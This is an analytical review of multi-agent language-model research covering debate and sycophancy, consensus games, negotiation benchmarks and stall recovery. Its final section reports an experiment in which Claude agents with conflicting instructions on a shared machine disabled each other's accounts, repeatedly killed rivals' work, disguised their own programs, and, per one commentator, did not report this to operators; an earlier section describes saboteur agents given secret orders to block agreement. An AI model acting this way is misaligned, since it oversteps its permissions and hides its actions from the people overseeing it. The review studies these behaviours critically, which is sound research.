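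Several methods try to make discussion favour the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* lets agents attach a confidence score to each answer, and proves that belief in the right answer then tends to rise, provided that agents are more confident when they are right. In the urn example, if a right answer added two balls and a wrong answer one, an agent's expected belief would rise from 70% to about 74% in a single round. If models are just as confident when they are wrong, the gain disappears. The study also makes the agents more diverse, which doesn't change the martingale but raises the chance that the group starts out right.

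*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains agents to criticise what they read, and adds the weight of this private critique to the urn. An agent's belief in the right answer rises on average if the critique puts a larger share of its weight on that answer than the agent already did. For an agent that is 70% sure of the right answer, that share must exceed 70%, so raising belief this way also gets harder as agents improve.

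Unequal roles break the first premise, that agents match those they read. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a leader reads advice from supporters one at a time, and the supporters do not revise their answers in response to each other. The researchers prove that the martingale result no longer applies to the leader, but this does not show that the leader improves. By the formula above, a leader with 10 balls and a belief of 60% that reads one supporter with a belief of 80% can expect to rise to 61.8%. With the roles reversed, the leader can expect to fall from 80% to 78.2%. The arrangement helps if the supporters know something that the leader does not, or if the leader can recognise a good objection, but the proof does not establish either condition.

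### Agents that give way

When an agent drops a right answer after reading its peers' responses, the log shows the change but not the reason for it. A bad argument may have convinced the agent, or it may have followed the majority. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) study a related tendency, sycophancy, in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They define it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. Among debates that begin with the agents divided and at least one of them right, they measure the share that fail to end with everyone agreeing on the right answer, which they call the disagreement collapse rate.

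The name of the rate is misleading because the rate includes disputes that never collapsed. A debate counts as a failure if the agents agree on a wrong answer or are still arguing when the rounds run out. The difference matters in practice because users can tell from an open dispute, but not from a false consensus, that something needs checking. Reports should give the share of each outcome separately.

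On MMLU Pro, a test of academic knowledge, pairs of Qwen3 32B agents had a collapse rate of 62.7%, and groups of three had 31.7%. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger groups are more resilient to sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that a divided trio has a majority, which is usually right, while a divided pair is split evenly. If three independent agents were each right 66.5% of the time, as a single Qwen was on this test, and the odd one out always gave in, the rate would be 33.5%, so a group of complete conformists would do about as well as the real one. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the same calculation gives 14.5%, but the real rate was 43.4%, so something else must have raised it. The agents may have shared errors, or dissenters may have refused to change their answers.

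The same doubt applies to the gain in accuracy. A single Qwen agent scored 66.5% on MMLU Pro, and three debating agents scored 72.1%. A majority vote among three independent agents, each 66.5% accurate, would be right about 74% of the time, so voting alone could account for the whole gain.

Yao and colleagues also varied sycophancy directly. They wrote eight versions of the system prompt, ranging from a "troublemaker" that thinks independently and disagrees when it sees cause to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if that makes it less accurate. Groups of only peacemakers did worst, and groups that mixed the two did best. When a judge decided the outcome, the judge's level of sycophancy made little difference. Because the researchers set the personality themselves, this is better evidence that agreeableness causes errors than any count taken from natural debates, although it shows the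 effect of an exaggerated instruction rather than how agreeable models are by default.

An agent should sometimes give way when a peer disagrees, depending on how reliable the peer is. Suppose the agent is 70% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question. If the peer has a record of being right 90% of the time, the agent's confidence should drop to about 21%, and it should change its answer. If the peer is right only 60% of the time, the agent's confidence should drop to 61%, and it should keep its answer. To test this kind of judgement, the experimenter has to control the peers' records. *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* introduces KAIROS, a test with this control. A model takes part in a quiz with simulated peers, such as experts, novices, noisy crowds and adversaries, and sees their current answers and a history of earlier exchanges with them. The history lets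 researchers study rapport, the trust a model builds up in a particular peer.

In KAIROS, larger models resisted social influence better than smaller ones and benefited from prompts that warned against it. The smaller models needed carefully designed training. A model should also give more weight to peers with better records, and an experimenter can test this by showing it the same answer from peers with different records.

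Models also seem to converge when nobody asks them to. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one cast as an analyst and one as an ethicist, debate 362 controversial topics from an online forum. Software scored how similar their final positions were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.880 after three rounds and only slightly higher, 0.892, after seven. These topics have no right answer, so the scores don't measure accuracy. They are also hard to interpret as agreement, because two texts on one subject tend to score high even when one supports a proposal and the other opposes it, and the study has no baseline of positions that agents wrote without talking.

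In a second experiment by Reza, two contrarian agents running on a different model often failed to converge under a neutral moderator, but agreed much more when the moderator's role was to build consensus. Their self-reported confidence and effort did not change. A moderator can therefore produce agreement without any sign that the agents have become more confident in it, which would be a reason to distrust the result in a dispute about facts.

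### Where failed debates go wrong

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, programming and other fields, and classified the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9% of these debates, the models failed to recover from an error. This figure follows largely from the choice of cases, because a debate that contains a mistake and ends wrong has, by definition, not recovered.

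Comparing failed debates with successful ones is more informative. Pitre and colleagues had a model label the errors in 500 debates that ended with the right answer, without telling it the outcome. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. A wrong framing of the question persisted across rounds in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. So a group's success seems to depend less on avoiding mistakes than on what happens after someone makes one. However, a grader that reads a whole debate can often guess whether the final answer was right, and may label an agreement "premature" when the answer looks wrong.

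Many of the failures emerged in round 2, when agents first read each other's answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found the same pattern with a cleaner method when they reran the votes on which part had caused a system to fail. Reading each other's assessments made the agents converge on one part, often the wrong one. Only the reading differed between these runs and the private votes, so it is safe to conclude that reading caused the loss of accuracy. Letting the agents question each other afterwards broke up the convergence but did not restore the accuracy of the private votes.

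Pitre and colleagues also used the same questions to compare designs that differed in one respect. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but groups more often suppressed a right answer that only a minority held. Assigning roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy stopped agents from switching back and forth but did not make them right more often. Letting the agents look up documents did help. On questions that need several linked facts, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. This is consistent with the martingale argument, since seven copies of a model share much the same knowledge and a document adds some that none of them had.

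### What the remedies cost

The cheapest remedy is to vote on the first answers and stop. A debate generates those answers anyway, so an experimenter can record the early vote at no extra cost and see whether the discussion improved on it. Yoa and colleagues compared the alternatives on 500 mathematics problems, giving these results and average tokens per problem:

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tokens | GPT-4.1 mini | Tokens |
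|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
| Debate, three agents, two rounds | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
| Leader with supporters | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

Debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote and was no more accurate with either model. It beat the vote on one set of harder problems, where GPT-4.1 mini scored 86.4% after debate and 84.7% by vote, but it used about two and a half times as many tokens. In the table, the leader solved four more problems than the vote with Gemini and two more with GPT-4.1 mini. Those differences could easily be due to chance, but the saving in tokens is far too large to be explained that way.

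A vote cannot help when the right answer is in the minority, so other remedies keep the discussion and try to stop agents from abandoning right answers. *Debate or Vote* measured the possible gain by locking in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, which raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%. This requires knowing the answers, so the researchers also tried using the majority's answer as a stand-in for the truth. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both scored about 76% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% from a plain vote, which needs no discussion.

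Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, go the other way and instruct agents to resist the majority. The prompt describes a setting in which some agents are adversaries, asks each agent to look for flaws in the others' reasoning, and tells it to change its answer only when its own is clearly wrong. In their model, the probability that an agent gives response $r$ is

$$P(r) \propto P_{\text{in}}(r)\, e^{\beta S(r)},$$

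where $P_{\text{in}}$ is what the agent would say on its own, $S$ measures how well the response agrees with its peers, and $\beta$ is the agent's conformity. A prompt that encourages criticism can make $\beta$ negative.

The formula also shows that an instruction to resist the majority helps agents when the majority is wrong but hurts them when it is right. Take a yes-or-no question where $S$ is 1 for the majority's answer and 0 for the other, and an agent that would be right 60% of the time on its own. If the majority is wrong, the agent is right 36% of the time when it leans toward the majority ($\beta = 1$) and 80% when it leans away ($\beta = -1$). If the majority is right, an agent that would be right only 40% of the time on its own is right 64% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 20% with $\beta = -1$. Cui and colleagues observe this stubbornness on simple tasks, where majorities are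 usually right, and therefore offer a second version without the instruction. To choose between the versions, the user has to know in advance which kind of task it is.

*FREE-MAD* also replaces the final vote with a score based on the whole debate. An answer gains points when an agent adopts it and loses points when an agent abandons it, with early changes counting more. The method needs only one round of discussion, so it takes less computation than a longer debate but more than a vote. It relies on the assumption that agents who change their minds are usually moving towards the truth. In the museum example, five of the six changes went the other way, so the score would have rewarded the errors. Users can check the assumption beforehand by counting how often agents switch to right and wrong answers on questions with known answers.

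Another approach controls which peers each agent reads. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, measure how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. One small program then selects the peers each agent will read next, and a second sets how random its next answer will be. The researchers report higher accuracy with fewer tokens, since agents read less. The method leaves the language models unchanged but requires training both programs, with a reward for each debate that ends in the right answer. This training needs questions with known answers, and a user would have to check that the programs still help on other questions. Similarity alone does not show whether a consensus is correct.

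Wu and colleagues object to simpler filters that pass on only confident answers, because models are often confident when wrong. This objection is also relevant to the leader with supporters, where the leader first answers alone and the software checks the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. If they show enough doubt, the leader consults a critic, then a supporter, then if necessary an expert, and stops as soon as the doubt is low enough. Yoa and colleagues found that these probabilities help predict whether the answer is right. On 2,000 answers, the leader was right 85.5% of the time when the least certain word had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when that word's probability was below 0.5.

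They also prove a lower limit on the gain. Accuracy rises by at least $u\rho\delta$ if the leader is in doubt on a share $u$ of questions, a peer then supplies a right answer with probability at least $\rho$, and seeing that answer raises the leader's chance of being right by at least $\delta$. With invented values of $u = 20\%$, $\rho = 0.6$ and $\delta = 25$ percentage points, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof assumes that the leader loses nothing when its peers have no right answer to offer, but that is when a sycophantic leader would give up a right answer of its own. Nobody reviews the answers that the leader gives with full confidence, and about one in seven of those were wrong.

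A judge can also decide between the debaters, though this requires one more model. In the debates of Yao and colleagues, a judge raised the accuracy of two Llama agents on MMLU Pro from 62.0% to 65.6%. But the judge ran on Qwen, which scored 66.5% on its own, so the user would have got better answers by asking Qwen directly. A judge needs evidence that it can check. The prompts in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) tell debaters to offer tests whose failure would overturn the result and quotations that someone can verify, and debaters lose credit for repeating themselves. In the museum, a debater that quoted the "none" in the painting's file would give the judge something to look up, no matter how many agents had repeated that the director granted an exception.

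## Reaching agreement and striking deals

When models debate a question of fact, the experimenter can check the result against the right answer. Often there is no right answer, and the agents only need to agree, for example on a file name, a meeting time or a price. If the agents have no preference among the options, a failure to agree cannot come from a conflict of interest, so the experiment shows whether they can coordinate at all.

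### Settling on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and told the group to agree on a single number. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short public reason, read the others' proposals, and voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents ended up with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

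Only 41.6% of runs succeeded when every agent was honest. The larger of the two models, Qwen3 14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller, Qwen3 8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. A warning that saboteurs might be present lowered Qwen3 14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

The researchers then grouped eight honest agents with one to four faulty ones that had secret orders to prevent agreement. Even one faulty agent made success much rarer. The honest agents usually ran out of rounds and seldom stopped on a bad result. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that failures come mainly from stalled talks and rarely from corrupted values.

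The design favours this result. The faulty agents were told to block agreement, so they had no reason to steer the group to a particular number. They could also vote, and with four of them among twelve agents, the game could end only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. The honest agents' instructions were inconsistent: one line required all agents to propose the same number, and another required only the honest ones to do so. An honest agent that followed the stricter line would keep voting to continue as long as a faulty one proposed a different number. Some runs may therefore have timed out even though the honest agents already shared a number. An experimenter can check this by separately recording the round in which the honest agents' numbers first match and the round in which they vote to stop.

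### A rule against faulty agents

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) borrowed a remedy from the theory of computer networks. Before an agent reads the proposals, software sorts them and discards the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest, where $B$ is the number of faulty agents. The theory guarantees that some procedure can bring a fully connected group of $N$ agents to agreement if $N \ge 3B + 1$. Five agents can therefore tolerate one faulty agent but not two.

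Suppose four honest agents propose 20, 22, 23 and 25, and a faulty one proposes 49. An agent that averaged all five would move to 28, higher than any honest proposal. The rule removes 20 and 49, and the average of the other three is 23. If the faulty agent proposes 21 instead, the rule removes 20 and 25. The 21 remains, but it lies between two honest proposals, so it can't move the group outside the range of the honest proposals.

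In the experiment, 15 honest copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, played against faulty agents that pushed towards 0 or 50. Each copy still chose its own next number after reading the shortened list. The honest agents agreed in nearly every run with the rule, but often failed to agree without it, even when there were few faulty agents. The samples were small (30 runs per condition in the main test and 10 in the others). In the smaller tests with two faulty agents, the success rate ranged from 0% to 80% without the rule, depending on the settings, but stayed at 90% or above with it, so the benefit is probably real.

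The faulty agents were easy to defend against, because the rule is designed to remove extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent proposing numbers inside the honest range could get past it. The rule may also help by leaving the agents little to disagree about. In one test, all 15 agents were honest, but success still rose from 60% to 100% when the software discarded the six lowest and six highest proposals, leaving only about three in the middle. A test condition in which the software simply picks the middle proposal would show what the models contribute.

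The rule also requires proposals that software can sort, which excludes most plans and texts. The near-perfect rate is not comparable to the 41.6% reported by Berdoz and colleagues, because Anand and Pappas ended every run after a fixed number of rounds, without a vote, and counted any shared number as a success.

### A thousand agents and two options

Much larger groups can agree without being told to. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), half the agents start with one meaningless label and half with another. The software picks an agent at random, shows it every other agent's current label and prompts it to choose one of the two. Agents keep no memory of earlier turns. A run ends when all the agents have the same label or when each has chosen ten times on average. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all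 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

Nine of the ten models followed the same curve. Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. An agent then chooses the first option with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right],$$

where $\beta$, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. In a 60–40 split, $m = 0.2$. An agent with $\beta = 1$ picks the leading option about 60% of the time, so the lead hardly changes. With $\beta = 3$ it does so 77% of the time, and the lead grows.

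Unanimity requires a stronger force in larger groups. Even when everyone agrees, an agent switches to the other option with probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents can expect fewer than one such switch per round if $N e^{-2\beta} < 1$, that is, if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

The threshold rises from about 2.0 for 50 agents to 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, $\beta$ falls as the group grows, so at some size it drops below the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. When they let a group of 150 Llama agents split according to their choices and start again, the group kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

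*Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, and the press reported that 1,000 agents had agreed unprompted. The evidence at that size is thin. The coordination time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from one run, and the claim about Claude 3.5 Sonnet rests on its majority force, which was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents. The agents also had no information to base their decisions on except the others' choices. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. Following the majority is harmless in this experiment, but in a debate it can lead a group to agree on a wrong answer.

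It is unclear why the majority force weakens in larger groups. Agents may misread long lists of opinions, although De Marzo and colleagues found that performance on simple counting tasks did not differ much between models or list lengths. Showing agents the totals, such as "520 for A, 480 for B", instead of the list would test this explanation. If the majority force then stopped weakening as groups grew, the cause was probably misreading.

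These experiments seem to disagree about whether models can reach agreement, but they set different tasks:

| | Berdoz and colleagues | Anand and Pappas | De Marzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Whole numbers from 0 to 50 | Whole numbers from 0 to 50 | Two labels |
| Instruction to agree | Yes | Yes | No |
| What an agent sees | Proposals, short reasons and its own notes | Last round's proposals, with or without the extremes | Every other agent's current choice |
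| Who moves | All at once | All at once | One agent at a time |
| End of the run | Two-thirds vote to stop, or 50 rounds | Fixed number of rounds | Unanimity, or about ten choices per agent |

The number of options probably matters most. With two labels, one soon has a lead that agents can follow. In the number game, nearly nine in ten groups of four start with four different numbers, so there is no majority at first. When agents move simultaneously, two can also swap numbers and still disagree, which cannot happen when they take turns. Groups in the number game also have to vote after agreeing, whereas agreeing on a label is enough to succeed. The models differed too, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes. Running the number game with only two numbers on the same model would isolate the effect of the number of options.

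### What makes a good deal

Agents with opposed interests need more than a common choice, because each option favours one side. Suppose a museum will pay up to €800 for a display case, and the seller will accept no less than €600. Any price from €600 to €800 leaves neither side worse off than no deal, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement. At €650, the museum gains €150 and the seller gains €50. Their combined gain of €200 is called the surplus, and any other price in the zone divides the same €200 differently.

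Other terms can increase the surplus. If delivery within a week is worth €90 to the museum and costs the seller €30, including it adds €60. A deal is efficient if it yields the largest possible surplus, here €260. At €760 with fast delivery, each side gains €130. At €700 without it, each gains €100, so that deal is fair but not efficient.

If the museum can pay at most €500, the agents should not make a deal. At €550, for example, each side would lose €50, and fast delivery would recover only €60 of that combined €100 loss. If the museum can pay up to €550, the two sides' price limits still do not overlap, but including fast delivery makes a deal possible. At €635, each side would then gain €5. An experimenter should therefore work out the best available package before labelling a case as one where the agents should not make a deal.

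### Bargaining against a rational benchmark

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared models' play with the best possible play in a supply-chain negotiation. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The prompts disclose everything else, including how much each side discounts a later deal.

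The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each side makes its best offers given the other's strategy, and the seller uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the buyer's demand from the buyer's actions. If the seller moves first, a buyer with high demand accepts at once and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer, so the response reveals the buyer's demand. If the buyer moves first, its opening offer reveals its demand. Players who follow this equilibrium therefore settle in 1.25 rounds on average.

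In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the available surplus, but took an average of 2.98 rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a deal worth 100 in the first round is worth 81 in the third. After discounting, the models kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. A round between models may take only seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. The number of rounds alone is also a poor measure of skill, since the most capable models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but obtained more of the undiscounted surplus (98.9% against 91.0%).

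The weaker models also made deals that lost money. If 50 units cost a seller 1,500 to supply, agreeing to sell them for 1,400 loses 100. Both sides had instructions to reject such contracts, yet in the weakest group of models one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% in the middle group and zero in the strongest. Software could catch these errors by calculating each side's profit before a contract takes effect.

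The division of the surplus depended on which company made the models. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer received an average of 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. When the strongest models from different companies bargained, swapping their roles shifted the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. An experimenter who tests a pair with the roles assigned only one way may therefore mistake an advantage of the role for bargaining skill. The discount factors mattered even more, explaining 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in the division.

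Both sides could profit from a deal in every scenario, so the high agreement rate doesn't show whether the agents can recognise a good contract or would agree to almost anything.

### Easy agreement, poor deals

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticPay, a test with more terms to negotiate. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. Each agent has private preferences over the price and other terms, such as the length of a lease, and a deal requires both sides to propose identical contracts within 20 rounds.

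Across five models, only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations timed out, but the agreements obtained just 57% to 67% of the largest possible surplus. For each agreement, let $r_b$ and $r_s$ be the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of that maximum. Liu and colleagues counted a deal as both fair and efficient if $r_b + r_s$ was within about 0.05 of 1 and $r_b r_s$ was at least 0.20. When the gains sum to 1, the second condition allows a split as uneven as 72–28, but no model met both conditions in more than 8.9% of its agreements.

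In the museum example, the deal at €760 with fast delivery passes because both fractions are 0.5. The deal at €700 without fast delivery fails because both are 0.38. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the full surplus in 21.2% of its agreements, and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Reporting only the surplus would miss that many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided, and that the share of all agreements that were both efficient and fair was nearly the same for the two models, at 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4.

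Some of the surplus may be lost because the prompts told agents to keep their preferences confidential. A profitable exchange is harder to find when the buyer cannot say how much it values fast delivery. Repeating the experiment with disclosure allowed would show how much of the loss is due to secrecy and how much to poor reasoning. AgenticPay's overall score also rewards agreement for its own sake. A valid first-round deal that gives one side nothing still earns 20 points out of 100, while a timeout loses about 3. The overall score is therefore best read alongside the surplus figures.

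### When no deal is the right result

Testing whether agents can refuse a deal requires cases where no price is acceptable to both sides. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in TERMS-Bench, where a model negotiates one price with a simulated buyer or seller. Fixed formulas, with some randomness, determine the simulator's prices and decisions, and a language model only writes the wording of its messages. Every model faces the same 1,800 cases, and in a third of them there is no price both sides would accept (no "zone of possible agreement").

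Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in those cases, and the other did so in one case in 600 (0.17%). This looks better than the loss-making contracts in the supply-chain study, but the task was easier. An agent only had to compare a price with its own limit, while the supply-chain agents had to estimate profit from uncertain demand. The simulator also refused any price beyond the simulator's own limit, so an agent could break its limit without a deal following. Zhang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 broke its limit in no-deal cases without ever closing a deal in them. Experimenters should record unacceptable offers as well as unacceptable deals, because a counterpart that doesn't always enforce its own limit might accept such an offer.

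When a deal was possible, every model except GPT-4o-mini closed one at least 95% of the time. The more telling difference was in how much of the surplus each kept for itself:

| Negotiator | Deals when one was possible | Share of surplus kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance to the limit | 99.9% | 38.7% |
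| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |

The share of the surplus a model keeps is counted as zero if the negotiation fails. Because price only divides the surplus, this share measures how well a model bargains for one side, not joint efficiency. All 13 models kept less when the simulator's messages gave honest clues to its bargaining stance than when they revealed little about it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much. The simulator allows clean comparisons of this kind, but it cannot show what happens when both sides adapt to each other.

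### Recording how a negotiation ends

A single rate of agreement combines endings that call for different judgements. The log should distinguish at least four:

| Ending | Evidence in the log | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | One side accepts the other's exact terms | Whether either side loses by them |
| Walked away | One side gives an explicit command to leave | Whether an acceptable deal existed |
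| Timed out | The limit arrives while offers are still changing | How far apart the last offers were |
| Repeated itself | Offers stop changing but messages continue | When the last real change occurred |

Agents may say they accept a deal while misunderstanding its terms. Liang and Xu had one language model extract the terms of each deal and a second model from another company check a sample of 300 negotiations. The two models agreed on which negotiations had ended in a deal, but the check revealed a contract in which GPT-4o-mini had entered a price per unit in the field for the total payment. A wider search found four such contracts. Requiring both agents to submit identical terms avoids this problem, but agents that agree in substance may then run out of time because their terms differ in a detail.

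If the software has no command for leaving a negotiation, an agent that correctly refuses every offer must keep talking until the limit, and its refusals look like stalling. If the command exists, walking away should count as a success when no acceptable deal existed and as a failure when one did.

The last offers help to distinguish a slow negotiation from a stuck one. If the gap between two sides shrinks from €200 to €120, €60 and €25 before time runs out, a few more rounds might close it, but they probably won't help if the gap stays at €200 throughout. The scheduling talks in which Smith and colleagues' influencers insisted on one slot to the end were stuck in this way.

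### Detecting and breaking stalls

Comparing the wording of messages is a poor way to detect a stall, because a model can repeat a demand in new words each time. In the museum scenario, agent A could ask for 24 weeks because the gallery is dim, then because the frame has protective glass, then because visitors love the painting. A better detector compares the proposed terms and flags a stall when neither side has changed any for, say, three rounds. It should also check for new facts, since evidence of an exception might lead B to change its decision even if A's demand stays at 24 weeks.

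If the detector ends every flagged negotiation, experimenters can't tell how often its flags are wrong. They should let a random sample of flagged negotiations continue and count how many still reach a deal.

Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, tested both detection and recovery in 30 runs in October 2026. The researchers work for AO, Inc., which designed the system. A team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents tried to get a sales meeting with a simulated executive. Fixed rules decided whether the executive agreed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only wrote the executive's replies. The team often fell into what the researchers call a "polite loop", in which every message was fluent and relevant but repeated an approach the executive had already rejected. The team got no meetings in five runs with ordinary sales instructions, and three in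 ten runs with written rules on how to present the offer.

In a harder version, the executive demanded that the team open a link to a confidentiality agreement, which the team's rules forbade. The detector, a simple rule, flagged a deadlock when the executive had sent the link and the team's last message had not repeated it. The software then erased the agents' conversation history and sent a recovery message the researchers had written in advance. This led to a meeting in all five runs, compared with none of five without the recovery step ($p = 0.008$).

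The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of erasing the history. In the runs without recovery, the software stopped as soon as it detected the deadlock, so the agents never had a chance to send another message. In the runs with recovery, the message was a fixed text and the executive kept its own memory, so the erasure could not have affected the result. The researchers had written the message to satisfy the executive's rules, which made success almost certain. In another arm, a model wrote the recovery message after the erasure, but all five attempts failed an automatic check against those rules, and the software sent the prepared text instead. Nakatsu and Wang acknowledge that their test has a known solution. The test shows that a prepared answer can get past a known obstacle, but it does not show that clearing a model's memory helps it find an answer.

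A better test would save each negotiation when it stalls and continue it from there in several ways. One copy could carry on unchanged, one could get a neutral reminder of the time left, one could lose its history, and one could get a new proposal from a mediator. Every copy should get the same number of further turns. If 20% of stalled negotiations recover by themselves and a remedy raises that to 60%, the experimenter needs about 23 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and far more for a smaller effect.

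The test should also include stalled negotiations where no acceptable deal exists. In these cases, the remedy should lead the agents to end the negotiation without a deal, since any deal would be a worse outcome.

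## Agents with incompatible instructions in one workspace

Unlike agents in a negotiation, agents that share a machine may learn of one another only when their own work disappears. Anthropic studied this in August 2026 by telling three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. No outcome could satisfy all three instructions, and at first none of the agents knew that the others existed.

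### Three agents and one program

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth, shared machine held a Python program. One copy had to migrate the program to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. All three had administrator rights on the shared machine, so each could remove the others' access. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs per model. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

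A run counted as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. All other runs counted as unsettled.

Anthropic gives an exact rate only for Mythos 5, which reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 94% to over 99%. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

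These categories describe only how a run ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, later restored their access and then agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counted the run as a truce. The 98% therefore includes runs in which an attack succeeded. More of the older models' runs ended in force, but that doesn't show that those models used force more often. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can resort to force sooner. Experimenters should record both the most serious hostile act in each run and how the run ended.

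The 120 runs per model also repeat a single dispute, so the rates may not carry over to others.

### How a conflict develops

Conflict begins when an agent finds changes it cannot explain, such as a different version of a program in place of the one it installed. Every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing it. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own programs, sometimes as another agent's.

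An agent's guess that another is hostile is wrong at first but soon becomes true. When an agent reinstalls its own version, it removes the other agent's, giving that agent evidence of an attack. By the second hour, an agent that investigates carefully will find real sabotage. An agent is therefore much more likely to find an innocent explanation if it looks early.

In some runs, the agents kept escalating. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did this because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In other runs, an agent worked out that its rivals had conflicting instructions and meant no harm, and the agents began to look for a way to stop.

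An agent could recognise the others as colleagues and still consider locking them out. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that revoking its rivals' access would be "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but it weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable. We cannot tell from this single excerpt how often agents reason this way.

### Apologies, contests and requests for a human

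In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised in text files or commit messages. They removed their hostile programs, explained how the conflict had arisen and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly by hiding a program.

An apology to the other agents may never reach the people who gave the instructions. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that the agents did not report their malicious actions to their operators afterwards. His claim seems to conflict with the agents' written requests for a human, unless a note left in the project's files does not count as a report. An experimenter could settle this by checking whether each agent's final message to its user mentions the conflict and the agent's own part in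 it.

Anthropic does not describe a human answering any of these requests, so it is unclear whether the agents would have accepted a decision that went against them. A further arm of the experiment could include a simulated supervisor who replies after half an hour and chooses one language at random. The two agents whose languages were not chosen should then stop work on the shared program.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents instead compared how well the program performed in each language and agreed to keep the best version. The agent responsible for the Rust version had expected Rust to win, and in its private reasoning it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to look as though it was choosing the measure to favor Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks.

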